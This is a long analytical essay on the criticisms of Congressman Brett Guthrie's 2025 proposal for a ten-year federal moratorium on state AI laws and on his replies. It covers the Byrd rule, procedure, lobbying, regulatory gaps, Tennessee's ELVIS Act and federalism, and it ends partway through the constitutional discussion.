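# Criticisms of Brett Guthrie's approach to AI governance and his replies

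## Guthrie's moratorium proposal and his case for it

Brett Guthrie, a Republican congressman from Kentucky, chairs the US House Energy and Commerce Committee. He served in the Army, worked in his father's manufacturing business and won his House seat in 2008. His committee writes federal law on energy, the environment, health care, telecommunications and consumer product safety, so its jurisdiction covers most commercial uses of artificial intelligence (AI). In May 2025 the committee added to a budget bill a ten-year ban, usually called the moratorium, on states and localities enforcing their own AI laws. The House passed the bill with the moratorium in it, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. *Democrats take the House* (ABC News, 2026) reported that Republicans lost their House majority in November 2026. Guthrie was still chairman at the start of December, but the chair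 goes to the majority party.

### Preemption, reconciliation and the Byrd rule

The moratorium was a form of preemption, in which federal law overrides conflicting state law when Congress legislates within its powers. The power at issue was Congress's authority under the Constitution's Commerce Clause to regulate trade among the states.

Most bills need the support of 60 of the 100 senators to end debate before the Senate can vote on them, but a budget reconciliation bill can pass the Senate by simple majority. Republicans held 53 Senate seats in 2025, so a reconciliation bill could become law without any Democratic votes.

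In return, the procedure restricts what a bill may contain. The Byrd rule bars provisions that don't affect the budget, or whose budgetary effect is only incidental to a policy aim. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that opposed the ban, describes the enforcement process in its *Guide to Congress’ proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025). Any senator may object to a provision, and the presiding officer rules on the advice of the Senate parliamentarian, a non-partisan official. Waiving the rule takes 60 votes.

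### What the moratorium would have banned

The committee published its text on Sunday 11 May 2025. Two days before the committee was due to vote, Bracy, an editor at the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quoted the central sentence: "no state or political subdivision may enforce any law or regulation" on AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, for ten years from the day the bill became law. States could still have passed AI laws and kept existing ones, but they could not have enforced them.

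The moratorium's scope depends on the bill's definitions, which appear in AGORA's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 43201* (2025), a copy of the House text in an online archive of AI policy documents. The bill defines an AI system as any hardware, tool or data system that runs even partly on AI. It defines an automated decision system as any computational process that produces a simplified result, such as a score or a recommendation, "to materially influence or replace human decision making". The process can use machine learning or ordinary statistical modelling. The moratorium would therefore cover a formula that a landlord uses to score tenants, even if nobody would call it AI.

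The House text left some state laws enforceable. A provision survived to the extent that breaking it carried a criminal penalty. Laws that help AI along also survived, but to qualify as one of these a law had to meet all of the following conditions:

- Its primary purpose and effect had to be removing legal obstacles to AI, or streamlining procedures such as permitting, zoning and procurement so as to speed its adoption.
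- It could place no substantive requirement on AI (on design, performance, data handling, documentation, civil liability or tax, for example) unless federal law imposed that requirement, or a general law imposed it equally on other systems doing comparable work.
- Any fee or bond had to be reasonable, based on cost, and the same for comparable systems.

The text is less clear about general laws, such as a state's statute against consumer fraud. A fraud statute does not exist to promote AI, so it fails the first condition. It stays enforceable only if applying it to an AI product does not count as "regulating" AI. Supporters of the ban read it that way. The IAPP reported that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican on the committee, said that where consumer protection laws do not single out AI, "the states will be free to do that".

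The criminal-penalty exemption and a phrase limiting the ban to AI "entered into interstate commerce" were both late additions. A committee spokesperson told the IAPP that the changes followed talks with consumer protection groups, and that they mattered for enforcing laws on child sexual abuse material and for keeping criminal penalties for AI abuses intact. The commerce phrase probably narrowed the ban very little, since almost any AI product on sale crosses a state line, but it tied the wording to the constitutional power Congress was relying on.

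### From committee text to the 99–1 vote

The committee met on the afternoon of 13 May, finished the next day, and approved the moratorium by 29 votes to 24. Some accounts give 30–24, which was the vote on the health part of the bill. The committee voted on each part separately, and the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Full Committee Markup* (2025) lists 29–24 for the communications part, which contained the moratorium, and 30–24 for the health part. The health vote came last, and States Newsroom's *U.S. House panel passes GOP plan that cuts Medicaid by $625B* (2025) gave its figure as the committee's approval of the legislation. Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the committee's senior Democrat, offered an amendment to remove the moratorium, according to Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog. It failed 24–29.

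The House Budget Committee rejected the whole package on 16 May, as the IAPP noted, but Republican leaders revived it. The full House passed it on 22 May by 215 votes to 214.

In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, rewrote the provision to comply with the Byrd rule. His version of 5 June dropped the flat ban. Roll Call (2025) reported that it put $500 million into BEAD, the federal broadband grant programme, and required states to pause their AI regulation to be eligible for the money. The parliamentarian accepted this approach on 21 June. Four days later Cruz's committee released another draft, which renamed the ban a "temporary pause" and, according to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, tied access to BEAD money more closely to the pause.

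Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had opposed the provision. On Sunday 29 June she and Cruz agreed on five years instead of ten, with exceptions for laws on children's online safety and on the use of a person's name, image or likeness. The compromise lasted about a day. Axios (2025) traced the objections mainly to a new condition that would have required states to prove that even the excepted laws placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. During the Senate's long voting session, Blackburn abandoned the compromise and joined Democrats and the Republican Susan Collins on an amendment to strike the moratorium. The amendment passed 99–1 on 1 July. Inside Privacy, another law-firm blog, names Thom Tillis of North Carolina as the only senator to vote against it. President Trump signed the rest of the bill on 4 July.

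After the vote, Inside Privacy quoted Guthrie as saying, "We're still gonna work it." He added that he hoped for state preemption in the end.

### The argument from China

Guthrie gave his reasons for the moratorium in speeches while it was before Congress, and again in *Dominance, Deployment, and Safeguards*, an essay for the Orrin G. Hatch Foundation's 2025 policy review. The essay refers to events of that autumn, so he was writing after the Senate vote. He never mentions the moratorium there, but the essay contains the fullest version of the reasoning behind it.

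The title names the three pillars of his committee's approach to AI. Dominance means American companies should develop the leading systems and sell them abroad, so that other countries build on American technology and adopt American technical standards. Deployment covers the power stations, data centres and broadband this requires, and the use of AI across the economy. His examples of such use include shorter network outages, self-driving cars for elderly and disabled people, and less paperwork for doctors. He wants safeguards to be narrow protections against particular harms.

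Guthrie's case rests on the premise that leadership in AI will decide the contest between the United States and China, a view he took partly from Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. At an April 2025 hearing where Schmidt was a witness, Guthrie said Schmidt's book on AI had given him "a sense of mission", according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Chairman Guthrie Delivers Opening Statement at Full Committee Hearing on AI*. He compared the stakes to the dollar's position as the world's reserve currency. In the essay he writes that the rest of the century will belong either to America and its allies or to China.

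Guthrie has a fairly concrete worry that if other countries, or American firms themselves, come to build on Chinese AI, Beijing could cut them off or put pressure on them. He cites precedents in telecommunications equipment and in the mining and processing of critical minerals. He also notes that the Biden administration acted against Chinese-built connected vehicles on security grounds, which suggests that the worry is not limited to his party. This is the best-supported part of his case, but the evidence concerns the danger of relying on Chinese suppliers. It bears on state AI laws only if those laws would slow American firms enough for Chinese firms to overtake them.

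Guthrie tries to supply that link by arguing that the country has the talent and money but lacks energy and the right regulatory structure. "We have the brain power, we have the capital," he said at a lunch in Washington on 24 June 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Guthrie Promotes National AI Standard, Supports Moratorium* (2025). To illustrate the need for energy, he said he had been told that one Microsoft data centre can use as much power as the city of Seattle. On regulation, he relies on what business people tell him. He said in April that investors complain they cannot plan when the rules may change every two to four years with each election. Their complaint is plausible, and they make such decisions themselves, but they also have an interest in lighter rules, and Guthrie does not say how much investment the uncertainty has deterred.

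### Europe and the patchwork

Guthrie uses Europe as his example of bad regulation, saying that "onerous, conflicting, and confusing regulations" have kept its AI industry from getting off the ground. He names no company or rule. In the April statement, he said he had read somewhere that the American and European economies were of similar size in 2008 and that the American one is now about 80 per cent larger.

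The number is weak evidence here. The European Union's AI Act took effect only in 2024, and Hendrix (2025), in *Transcript*, recorded Gus Bilirakis, the Republican chairman of a May 2025 House hearing, saying there that the EU was still putting it into practice. A gap that opened over 17 years must have come mostly from other causes, perhaps including older European technology rules. If the comparison is in dollars, as is usual, the starting year also matters, because the euro reached its record high against the dollar in 2008, which made the European economy look unusually large.

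Guthrie then turns from Europe to the states, writing that a patchwork of state laws "would have the same effect". He does not explain how in the essay or name any state law. John Joyce of Pennsylvania, the committee's vice chairman, gave more detail when he stood in for Guthrie at the May hearing. According to Hendrix's transcript, Joyce said that more than 1,000 AI bills had been introduced across the country since January, with differing definitions, requirements and means of enforcement. He argued that the patchwork protects incumbents because large companies can pay lawyers to follow 50 sets of rules and start-ups cannot. He also warned of a cost to taxpayers, since the tools that federal agencies need may cost more or never exist if state rules hold developers back.

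Joyce's figure counts bills introduced, most of which never become law, so it overstates the burden that firms faced in 2025. But some Democrats shared the underlying worry. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts attacked the moratorium as a giveaway to the industry at the same hearing, but agreed in her opening remarks that a patchwork is bad for business and consumers. Jared Polis, the Democratic governor of Colorado, had signed one of the first broad state AI laws in 2024 but backed a moratorium, though his spokesman said he would prefer one lasting two to four years (Hendrix, 2025, *US House Committee Advances 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Regulation*).

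The EU's AI Act is a single law for the whole bloc, and Sean Heather of the US Chamber of Commerce told the May hearing that Europe would never let its member states regulate AI on their own. That supports Guthrie's case for one national rulebook. But any harm the Act has done comes from strict rules, not inconsistent ones, so the European experience is little evidence of what 50 differing but mild state laws would do.

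Cruz also argued for a moratorium by citing Congress's 1998 bar on certain internet taxes, which he credited with helping electronic commerce grow, according to Hendrix. He described it as a ten-year measure, but the 1998 act ran for three years, and Congress then renewed it several times. It also covered only taxes, a much narrower subject than everything a state might want to require of an AI system.

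Guthrie also argues that AI rules should be national because AI products cross state lines and the Commerce Clause gives Congress authority over interstate trade. At the June lunch, he acknowledged that the ban might not need to last the full ten years, only long enough for his committee to write a federal standard.

### The protections he favours

In the essay, Guthrie argues that Congress should pass "narrowly tailored" laws to address AI harms that existing law does not already cover. His model is the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which requires online platforms to remove sexually explicit images published without the subject's consent, including images made with AI. Guthrie stood beside President Trump at the signing on 19 May 2025, three days before the House passed the moratorium.

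He also wants stronger protection for children online, and his committee had worked on bills for children's privacy and safety the day before the April hearing. Finally, he wants one comprehensive national privacy law, so that people's rights do not vary by state. This implies replacing state privacy laws. He presents the national law as a way to restore trust without hurting entrepreneurs. When he wrote the essay, Congress had enacted only one of these measures, the TAKE IT DOWN Act.

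## Objections to how the moratorium was made: the budget bill, late notice and industry influence

### The budget bill

Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, told the Senate on 3 June 2025 that the moratorium did not belong in a budget bill because it was a policy change with no impact on the federal budget. He promised to raise a point of order, the formal objection that can remove a provision. His office published the speech as *Markey Blasts Republican Efforts to Ban State AI Regulation* (2025). Elizabeth Warren, the other Massachusetts senator, also argued that the ban broke the Senate's budget rules, according to Insurance Journal's *Tax Bill's Bid to Ban New AI Rules Faces Bipartisan Blowback* (2025).

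The legal scholar Gabriel Weil (2025), in *The House Reconciliation Bill's AI Preemption Clearly Violates the Byrd Rule*, set out the full argument against the House text:

1. A ban on enforcing state laws does not directly change federal spending or revenue, as a reconciliation provision must.
2. State AI laws might raise the prices that federal agencies pay for software, so a ban might save some money. But this saving would be remote and "merely incidental" to the policy aim.
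3. A provision with no budgetary effect of its own can still qualify if it is a necessary term or condition of some spending. The same section of the bill gave the Commerce Department $500 million to modernise its computer systems with commercial AI. Weil thought it absurd to call a ten-year national ban a necessary condition of that upgrade.

Weil supported the second step with two rulings from 2021, when Democrats held the Senate. The parliamentarian advised against including a higher minimum wage, although the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) had found that it would substantially affect the budget. She also advised against including legal status for some undocumented immigrants. Both provisions would have affected federal money more directly than the moratorium.

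The cost estimate also counted against the House text. *Briefly analyzing the 10-year moratorium amendment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, noted that CBO estimated the whole section would cost $500 million, exactly the sum it appropriated. The Congressional Research Service's *The Senate's Byrd Rule* (2025) explains that removing a necessary condition would normally change the estimate, but removing the moratorium apparently would not have changed it. This isn't conclusive, because under a 1993 precedent a provision can pass if CBO confirms that it has a budgetary effect but can't quantify it.

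Guthrie replied that the ban protected the $500 million. The IAPP reported him saying that the committee was adding "guardrails" against state laws "that can jeopardize our technological leadership" in order "to protect the integrity of this project". Jay Obernolte expanded on this argument in IT Brew's *How House Republicans are trying to modernize the Commerce Department* (2025), saying it made no sense to spend half a billion dollars on AI for government if every agency then had to navigate 50 states' rules. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who had worked with Obernolte on the House's AI task force, told the same outlet that the Commerce Department could upgrade without a ten-year moratorium.

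Lieu's argument was stronger. State laws could conceivably affect which products the department can buy, but a rule on how landlords score tenants has no obvious bearing on its computers, and Congress could have written a clause that protected only federal purchases. Guthrie's reference to technological leadership also weakens the budgetary reading, since that is a policy goal. Cruz called the ban "terrific policy" but said it was "not clear" that it would pass the Byrd rule, according to IAPP's *Congressional pushback on proposed US state-level AI law moratorium increases*.

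Cruz's rewrite had a stronger case under the Byrd rule. It offered states $500 million in new BEAD money on the condition that they pause their AI laws. Eligibility criteria usually pass the Byrd rule because they determine who receives federal money. Legislative Procedure's *What the Byrd Rule Actually Does* describes an earlier reconciliation bill that attached new conditions to grants for openly stated policy reasons and was allowed under the rule. Cruz's condition directly determined which states received money, whereas the case for Guthrie's version relied on state laws affecting the software market and, in turn, one department's purchases. Inside Global Tech's *Senate Parliamentarian Clears Revised State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Reconciliation Bill* (2025) interprets the change as a sign that the House text would probably have failed.

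The parliamentarian, Elizabeth MacDonough, cleared Cruz's version on 21 June, so it would not need 60 votes, according to Axios' *Senate parliamentarian greenlights AI moratorium* (2025). She then reopened her review. Democrats had argued that if a state kept enforcing its AI laws, the wording could put at risk all of BEAD's existing $42 billion, not only the new money. MacDonough met Cruz and Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on his committee, on the evening of 25 June. Cantwell told reporters the next day that MacDonough had asked for a rewrite, but Cantwell hedged about exactly what had been said, according to The Hill's *Senate parliamentarian requests AI moratorium be rewritten in 'big, beautiful bill'*. Cruz's office refused to discuss private consultations and accused Democrats of wishful thinking.

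The outcome on 27 June largely supported Cantwell's position. Senate Democrats announced that the provision complied with the Byrd rule only if its conditions applied just to the new $500 million, according to Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025). In *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium*, Arnold and Bullock (2025) argued that the text as it stood on the afternoon of 30 June, hours before the Senate struck it, still applied to the older money. They also found that it probably let private companies sue to block state AI laws. In their view this broke the rule too, because a company's right to sue is not a condition of a grant to a state. They thought simple amendments could fix both problems.

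The Byrd rule objection was strong against Guthrie's text and much weaker against Cruz's. MacDonough's reported rulings concerned only Cruz's text. Guthrie's committee broke no rule, because the Byrd rule does not bind the House.

Whether a budget bill was a good way to make this policy is a separate matter. Senator Robert Byrd, who wrote the rule, said in 1985 that he wanted to preserve the Senate as a place for deliberation. He complained that the reconciliation bill then before it contained 122 unrelated items and would get at most 20 hours of debate before a vote. The R Street Institute's *Limits of Budget Reconciliation Under the Byrd Rule's "Merely Incidental" Test* warns that without the rule's limits reconciliation becomes "a standing exception to regular order". That criticism is awkward for supporters of the ban because one of R Street's own analysts, Adam Thierer, had proposed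 an AI moratorium in May 2024, as Hendrix noted.

The moratorium fits Byrd's complaint well. It would have set national policy for a decade, and Guthrie's committee approved it before holding its May hearing on AI regulation. Democrats also tried to use reconciliation for big policy changes in 2021, but that doesn't make it any better suited to rules meant to last.

### Late notice

The committee published the text only two days before it met. At that meeting, Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat, called the ban a "shocking surprise addition", Hendrix reported. The full House voted eleven days after the text came out. By then the provision was on pages 278 and 279 of a very long bill.

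Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, wrote on X on 3 June that she had discovered the moratorium only after voting for the bill. She said she would have opposed the bill had she known, and threatened to vote against it if it returned from the Senate with the moratorium intact. The House had passed the bill by a single vote, so her opposition could have defeated it, although Republican leaders might have kept her vote by dropping the moratorium.

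Guthrie conceded on 11 June that "we didn't socialize" the moratorium among Republican colleagues as much as he would have liked, according to Mueller (2025), in *Top Republican casts doubt on future of megabill's 10-year AI regulatory ban*. At the Washington lunch on 24 June, however, he said the moratorium had been in the package from the beginning and should not have surprised anyone, Broadband Breakfast reported.

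Nobody hid the ban. Three days before the House vote, the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group critical of large technology companies, could already list coverage by Reuters and CNN and a protest from 40 state attorneys general. A member who missed all that bears some of the blame. But Guthrie agreed with his critics that having the text available is different from having time to discuss it. More consultation might not have saved the ban, since several Republican senators opposed it on its merits, but it would probably have shown him earlier how much resistance there was in his own party.

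In February 2026 Obernolte gave a different account, telling a policy conference that the moratorium was meant as "a messaging amendment", according to Route Fifty's *AI moratorium was never a 'long-term solution,' lawmaker says* (2026). He said its backers never expected it to leave the committee, and that he was "shocked" when it did, "flabbergasted" when the House passed it, and not at all surprised when the Senate removed it. He said it was intended to start a conversation about which AI rules belong to the federal government and which to the states.

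This account is hard to reconcile with what happened in 2025. The ban was part of the text that the committee's own leadership published, and Republicans had the votes to approve it. Obernolte spent June 2025 arguing that the Commerce Department's $500 million would be wasted without it, and Guthrie was still hoping on 24 June that the Senate would pass it. A sponsor also has a reason to play down his expectations after a 99–1 defeat. Obernolte's account is consistent on one point, though, because he had said in the committee debate that nobody wanted the moratorium to last ten years.

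If Obernolte's account is right, it strengthens the procedural objections. The provision would have been written to send a message, not to protect a federal investment, and colleagues who thought they were voting on a budget would have had even more reason to want a warning.

At the 11 June event, Mueller reported, Guthrie said that changes made without the other party get "undone" two years later, a criticism that seems to apply to his own method. He was talking about permits for energy projects such as pipelines and transmission lines, not AI. But he also said there that he wanted a bipartisan AI bill "because we need stability", so he evidently thought similar reasoning applied to the federal standard that was supposed to follow the ban.

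It applies less well to the ban itself. A new House majority cannot repeal a law alone, because repeal also needs the Senate and either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. A moratorium enacted in July 2025 could easily have outlasted the 2026 election. It would have been more vulnerable later, since a ten-year ban passed by one party would have faced at least two presidential elections before it expired. Investors had told Guthrie that they could not plan around rules that changed with each election.

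### Industry influence

Critics also saw the ban as a favour to technology companies. Sacha Haworth, director of The Tech Oversight Project, called it "one of the Big Tech lobby's most brazen power grabs yet" in the group's *Plot to Thwart State A.I. Laws Draws Condemnation From All Corners* (2025). In the same collection, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress described it as an unprecedented giveaway to industry. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, called it "a gift-wrapped favor to Big Tech".

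Business groups wanted the moratorium. The US Chamber of Commerce endorsed it on 6 June, when its technology policy director, Michael Richards (2025), argued that differing state laws amount to a tax on small businesses. Three days later the Chamber led a coalition letter making a similar case, CFO Dive reported. In *Congress Must Clear the Runway for American AI Innovation*, NetChoice, a technology trade association, applauded the committee's "notable leadership". The Consumer Technology Association urged Congress to keep the full ten years, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*.

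The AI developers were more guarded. In March, OpenAI had asked the White House for relief only from state rules on the safety risks of more advanced models, a much narrower request than the moratorium. At a Senate hearing on 8 May, Cruz asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a ten-year "learning period". Altman said he wasn't sure what the phrase meant but liked the idea of one light federal approach. Meta and OpenAI declined to comment on the House provision in June, Insurance Journal reported. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, openly criticised it, comparing it to ripping out a steering wheel with no way to put it back for ten years.

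Eight large technology companies spent $36 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2025, according to Minkin's *As Washington debates major tech and AI policy changes*. In the second quarter, when Congress was debating the moratorium, Meta spent $5.8 million, Amazon $4.5 million and Google $3.2 million. Axios' *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying spending as more industries shell out* (2025) also reported that Meta had spent $8 million in the previous quarter. All three companies listed AI among many other subjects, from online advertising to satellite communications, and the totals do not show how much they spent on the moratorium.

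Guthrie's campaign income rose sharply after he became chairman. *PAC donations flow to new committee chairs* (Salant, 2025) reports that he took $1.6 million from political action committees (PACs), through which companies and other interests fund campaigns, between January and September 2025, up from $651,800 in the same months two years earlier. About 100 of the PACs had never given to him before. Craig Holman of Public Citizen told Salant that this was influence peddling "at its rawest". The campaign's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (Guthrie for Congress, 2026) shows that PACs had supplied $2.56 million of its $4.01 million in contributions for the election cycle by 31 March 2026.

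Little of this came from AI companies. Guthrie's committee also oversees health care, energy and broadcasting, and Salant's examples include a carmaker and a television group. The one technology company Salant names, Oracle, gave $1,500. Citation Needed, which tracks political spending by the cryptocurrency and AI industries, counted $104,533 from companies and people in the two industries combined, about 2.5 per cent of the $4.19 million Guthrie had raised by mid-2026. It found no spending on his race by either industry's PACs.

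The individual donations are suggestive but don't establish that Guthrie backed the moratorium in exchange for money. Altman gave him the legal maximum in 2025, according to Massoglia (2025) in *Money in Politics Roundup*, but had also given $3,300 in October 2024 to Marsha Blackburn, who later helped defeat the ban. People linked to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, a large AI investor, gave Guthrie's campaign $28,000. The gifts that Follow the Crypto itemises, $7,000 each from Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and Chris Dixon, date from late November 2025, almost five months after the Senate vote, so they cannot have bought the moratorium. They may have been a reward for it or been made with the next attempt in mind. In December, Horowitz and Dixon gave $14,000 to Jake Auchincloss, a Massachusetts Democrat who had attacked the ban in June as a ten-year "free pass" for technology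 platforms.

These records show that Guthrie and the trade groups wanted the same thing and gave nearly the same reasons: the patchwork of state laws, the thousand state bills, and the burden on small firms. Lobbying could explain the similarity, but so could Guthrie's own convictions or Thierer's proposal, which had been public for a year. A draft that came from a company, or a change in Guthrie's position after a meeting or a donation, would be stronger evidence of influence, but his critics have produced neither.

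Guthrie does not appear to have answered the charge publicly, and he did not respond to Salant's requests for comment. He did discuss lobbying over another part of the bill when he was asked in June 2025 about Elon Musk and tax credits for electric cars. He said that he and Musk had met for breakfast the morning after the House vote and that the bill "didn't come up". He does not seem to have given a similar account of his contacts with AI companies.

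## Objections to overriding state laws without a federal standard

### The regulatory gap

In mid-May 2025, days before the House voted, 40 attorneys general from both parties wrote to congressional leaders to oppose the moratorium. They argued that states had passed laws against known harms, such as sexually explicit AI images, deepfakes meant to mislead voters and software that landlords use to set rents, while Congress had done very little. The moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing those laws and would not have replaced them with federal rules.

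Many of the critics would have accepted federal rules. Colorado's Democratic attorney general, Phil Weiser, wrote in *Attorney General Phil Weiser letter to Congress* that ideally Congress would set clear, enforceable limits on AI and let state attorneys general enforce them. Marsha Blackburn and Tennessee's Republican attorney general, Jonathan Skrmetti, held a joint press conference against the ban with two Democrats from Washington state, Maria Cantwell and Attorney General Nick Brown, according to Nashville Scene. *Sens., AGs Unite To Raise Alarm On State AI Moratorium* (Grande, 2025) reported that the four objected especially to the lack of similar federal protections. When the idea of a moratorium came back in November, 36 attorneys general wrote to Congress again, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes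 Federal Ban* (2025).

The ban's ten-year length made the lack of a federal standard a bigger problem. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that AI could change the world fundamentally within two years and that "in 10 years, all bets are off". He argued that without a clear federal plan, the ban would leave the country with neither state action nor a national policy. The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium* quotes his article. MeriTalk reported that experts at a House hearing on 5 June generally agreed that a patchwork of state laws could limit innovation, but could not predict what rules AI would need in a decade.

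Haykel (2025), in *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation*, examined 16 state laws and judged that the ban would probably void six, might void eight and would probably spare two. Republicans were the lead sponsors of five of the 14 laws at risk. Haykel works for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that opposed the ban, though he grants that preemption could help small firms by giving them one set of rules. Cantwell, in *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*, also listed parts of 17 states' privacy laws as at risk, including the law in Guthrie's own state, Kentucky. Those laws let people opt out of automated profiling and make companies assess its risks.

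Supporters of the ban denied that it would leave people unprotected. Frazier and Thierer (2025), in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, pointed to general laws on deception, discrimination and defective products, and to the federal agencies that already apply such laws to AI. They also argued that Congress had overridden state rules before without writing replacements. Their main example was the Telecommunications Act of 1996, under which states may not prohibit any company from offering telecommunications services.

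That precedent is weaker than it looks, because the 1996 act left a federal regulator, the Federal Communications Commission, in charge of the industry and let states keep even-handed rules to protect consumers and public safety. The point about general laws is better, but those laws mostly help people who already know something has gone wrong. A worker can sue over a discriminatory decision without any AI statute, but an Illinois law that Haykel expected the ban to void also requires employers to say when they use AI to make employment decisions.

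### A worked example: Tennessee's ELVIS Act

The size of the gap depends on how courts would have read the ban's exceptions. Tennessee's Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act, known as the ELVIS Act, shows how hard that was to predict. It took effect in July 2024 and extended an older law that gave people a property right in their name, photograph and likeness. The Tennessee General Assembly's *Public Chapter No. 588* (2024) adds the voice, whether real or simulated, and allows lawsuits against anyone who does the following without permission:

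- uses a person's name, photograph, voice or likeness in advertising or fundraising;
- knowingly publishes or distributes a person's voice or likeness;
- knowingly distributes an algorithm, software or other tool whose main purpose is to produce a particular person's photograph, voice or likeness.

The moratorium would have most directly affected the rule against distributing voice-cloning programs, which are AI systems under the House definition. It would have affected the rule on publishing less directly, because that rule concerns a recording, regardless of what produced it. Haykel raised this distinction about a Wisconsin law on political advertisements, noting that courts might treat the output of an AI system differently from the system itself.

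Tennessee's best argument was that the ELVIS Act is a general law. Cantwell's summary lists it among laws that "specifically call out AI", but the act never mentions AI. It treats an AI model that imitates a singer the same as an ordinary audio program that does so. The House text protected even-handed requirements like this, but it also required that the law exist to promote AI, and the ELVIS Act, like a fraud statute, does not.

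Lawyers disagreed about whether a law had to meet both conditions to qualify for the exception. Brody (2025), in *The Big Beautiful Bill Could Decimate Legal Accountability for Tech*, concluded that it did and that practically no law could. Frazier and Thierer listed the conditions as though meeting either one would be enough. The bill joins the conditions with "and", which supports Brody's reading. But his reading makes the reference to general laws almost redundant, a result courts try to avoid, and Frazier and Thierer note that judges may presume that Congress did not mean to displace state powers. Haykel added that it was uncertain whether a court would look only at the 2024 amendment, which Tennessee passed because of AI, or at the whole publicity rights statute, which is much older.

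The exception for criminal penalties gave Tennessee a second argument. The marked-up statute published by Right of Publicity Roadmap (2024) shows that unauthorised use is a misdemeanour as well as grounds for a lawsuit, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024) confirmed that this covers voice replicas, so prosecutors could have kept bringing charges over cloned voices. It is less clear whether singers could have kept suing. The House text saved a provision "to the extent that" breaking it carries a criminal penalty, which could mean the whole provision or only the prosecutions. Cantwell and Haykel thought civil claims under other states' deepfake laws were at risk. Distributing a cloning tool may not count as "use", in which case this exception would not have saved the rule on tools.

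The Senate drafts did not settle the matter. Haykel noted that Ted Cruz's June text dropped the criminal exception, although a state could have kept enforcing its laws if it gave up the broadband money. Cruz said on 26 June that his text "does not impact in any way the Elvis Act", according to Privacy Daily's *Cruz Says AI Moratorium Won't Impact Tennessee Copyright Law* (2025). Three days later, his compromise with Blackburn exempted publicity-rights laws, provided they did not unduly burden AI.

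In *The AI Moratorium*, Arnold and Bullock (2025) argued that the ELVIS Act would probably fail that test because nearly all of its burden falls on AI companies. The privacy group EPIC (2025) also thought that states might be unable to enforce such laws. The R Street Institute disagreed in *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*, arguing that publicity rights were already exempt and that the compromise only made that clearer. In December, Bullock (2025) wrote in *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* that four specialists might well give four different answers if asked what counts as a generally applicable law.

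Under the House text, criminal cases over cloned voices could probably still have gone ahead, but lawsuits against the makers of cloning tools would have been in serious doubt. Courts might have taken years to decide whether the ban blocked those lawsuits, even though Guthrie defended it partly as a way to give companies certainty.

### Guthrie's replies

Guthrie was flexible early on about the length of the ban. On 11 June 2025 he predicted that after Senate changes it would "probably not be the full 10 years", and he declined to "draw a red line" on what changes he would accept, Mueller reported. He wanted the ban to last at least long enough for Congress to pass a bipartisan federal standard.

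On 24 June Guthrie responded to the charge that the ban would leave a gap by saying, "We're not going to substitute something with nothing," according to Broadband Breakfast. After the Senate vote he told reporters that a freeze would let Congress pass a standard within two years. He had also backed the five-year compromise, according to Radio Ink's *Guthrie Vows to Revive AI Law Freeze Despite Senate Rejection*.

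The text of the bill did not support his assurance. The House version that AGORA reproduces set no deadline for a federal standard, did not require any agency to draft one, and had no clause ending the ban early if Congress failed to act. Guthrie was promising that Congress would act later, but the states would have lost their powers even if it never did.

The bill could not have guaranteed a federal standard, because no Congress can force a later one to pass a law. But the drafters could have made the ban expire after two years, or take effect only once a standard was in place. Guthrie did not explain why the ban should last ten years if he expected to need only two. The longer ban might even have made a standard less likely, because companies already free of state rules would have had less reason to accept federal ones. A standard was also uncertain because Congress had failed for years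 to pass the national privacy law that Guthrie wanted.

On 18 September, Guthrie said the moratorium had failed because there was no plan to put into effect if it passed (Hughes, 2025, *US AI legislation needs to complement state moratorium, Rep. Guthrie says*). The attorneys general had objected to the missing plan in May, as had Amodei in June, and Guthrie now agreed with them on this point. He was explaining why he lost, however, and did not necessarily accept that the ban itself was wrong. Later proposals addressed this gap, including a bipartisan House draft of June 2026 that combines a federal framework with a three-year limit on some state laws, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*.

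### The conservative federalism objection

Some of Guthrie's most damaging critics were Republicans who thought Washington was taking power from the states. Marjorie Taylor Greene called the ban "a pause for 10 years in federalism", MeriTalk reported. Privacy Daily counted Blackburn, Josh Hawley of Missouri and Rand Paul, a senator from Guthrie's state, among those defending states' rights. Hawley planned to work with Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, to remove the provision on the Senate floor. These critics and their allies in the states combined several complaints that need different answers.

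One objection is that the ban may violate the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states, or to the people, the powers that the Constitution does not give to the federal government. The Transparency Coalition quoted the law firm DLA Piper, which thought the ban could face a challenge on that ground. Goodman (2025) went further in *House Moratorium on State AI Laws is Over-Broad, Unproductive, and Likely Unconstitutional*.

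The most relevant precedent is probably *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), in which the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that stopped states from authorising sports betting. The Court held that Congress can regulate people and businesses but cannot give orders to state legislatures. It distinguished the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which also tells states what they may not do, reasoning that it in effect gives airlines a right to operate subject only to federal constraints. The moratorium's wording resembled the airline law's, but there were few federal AI rules. The missing standard was therefore a legal weakness as well as a political one, though a court could still have upheld the ban as giving companies a right to operate free of state AI rules.

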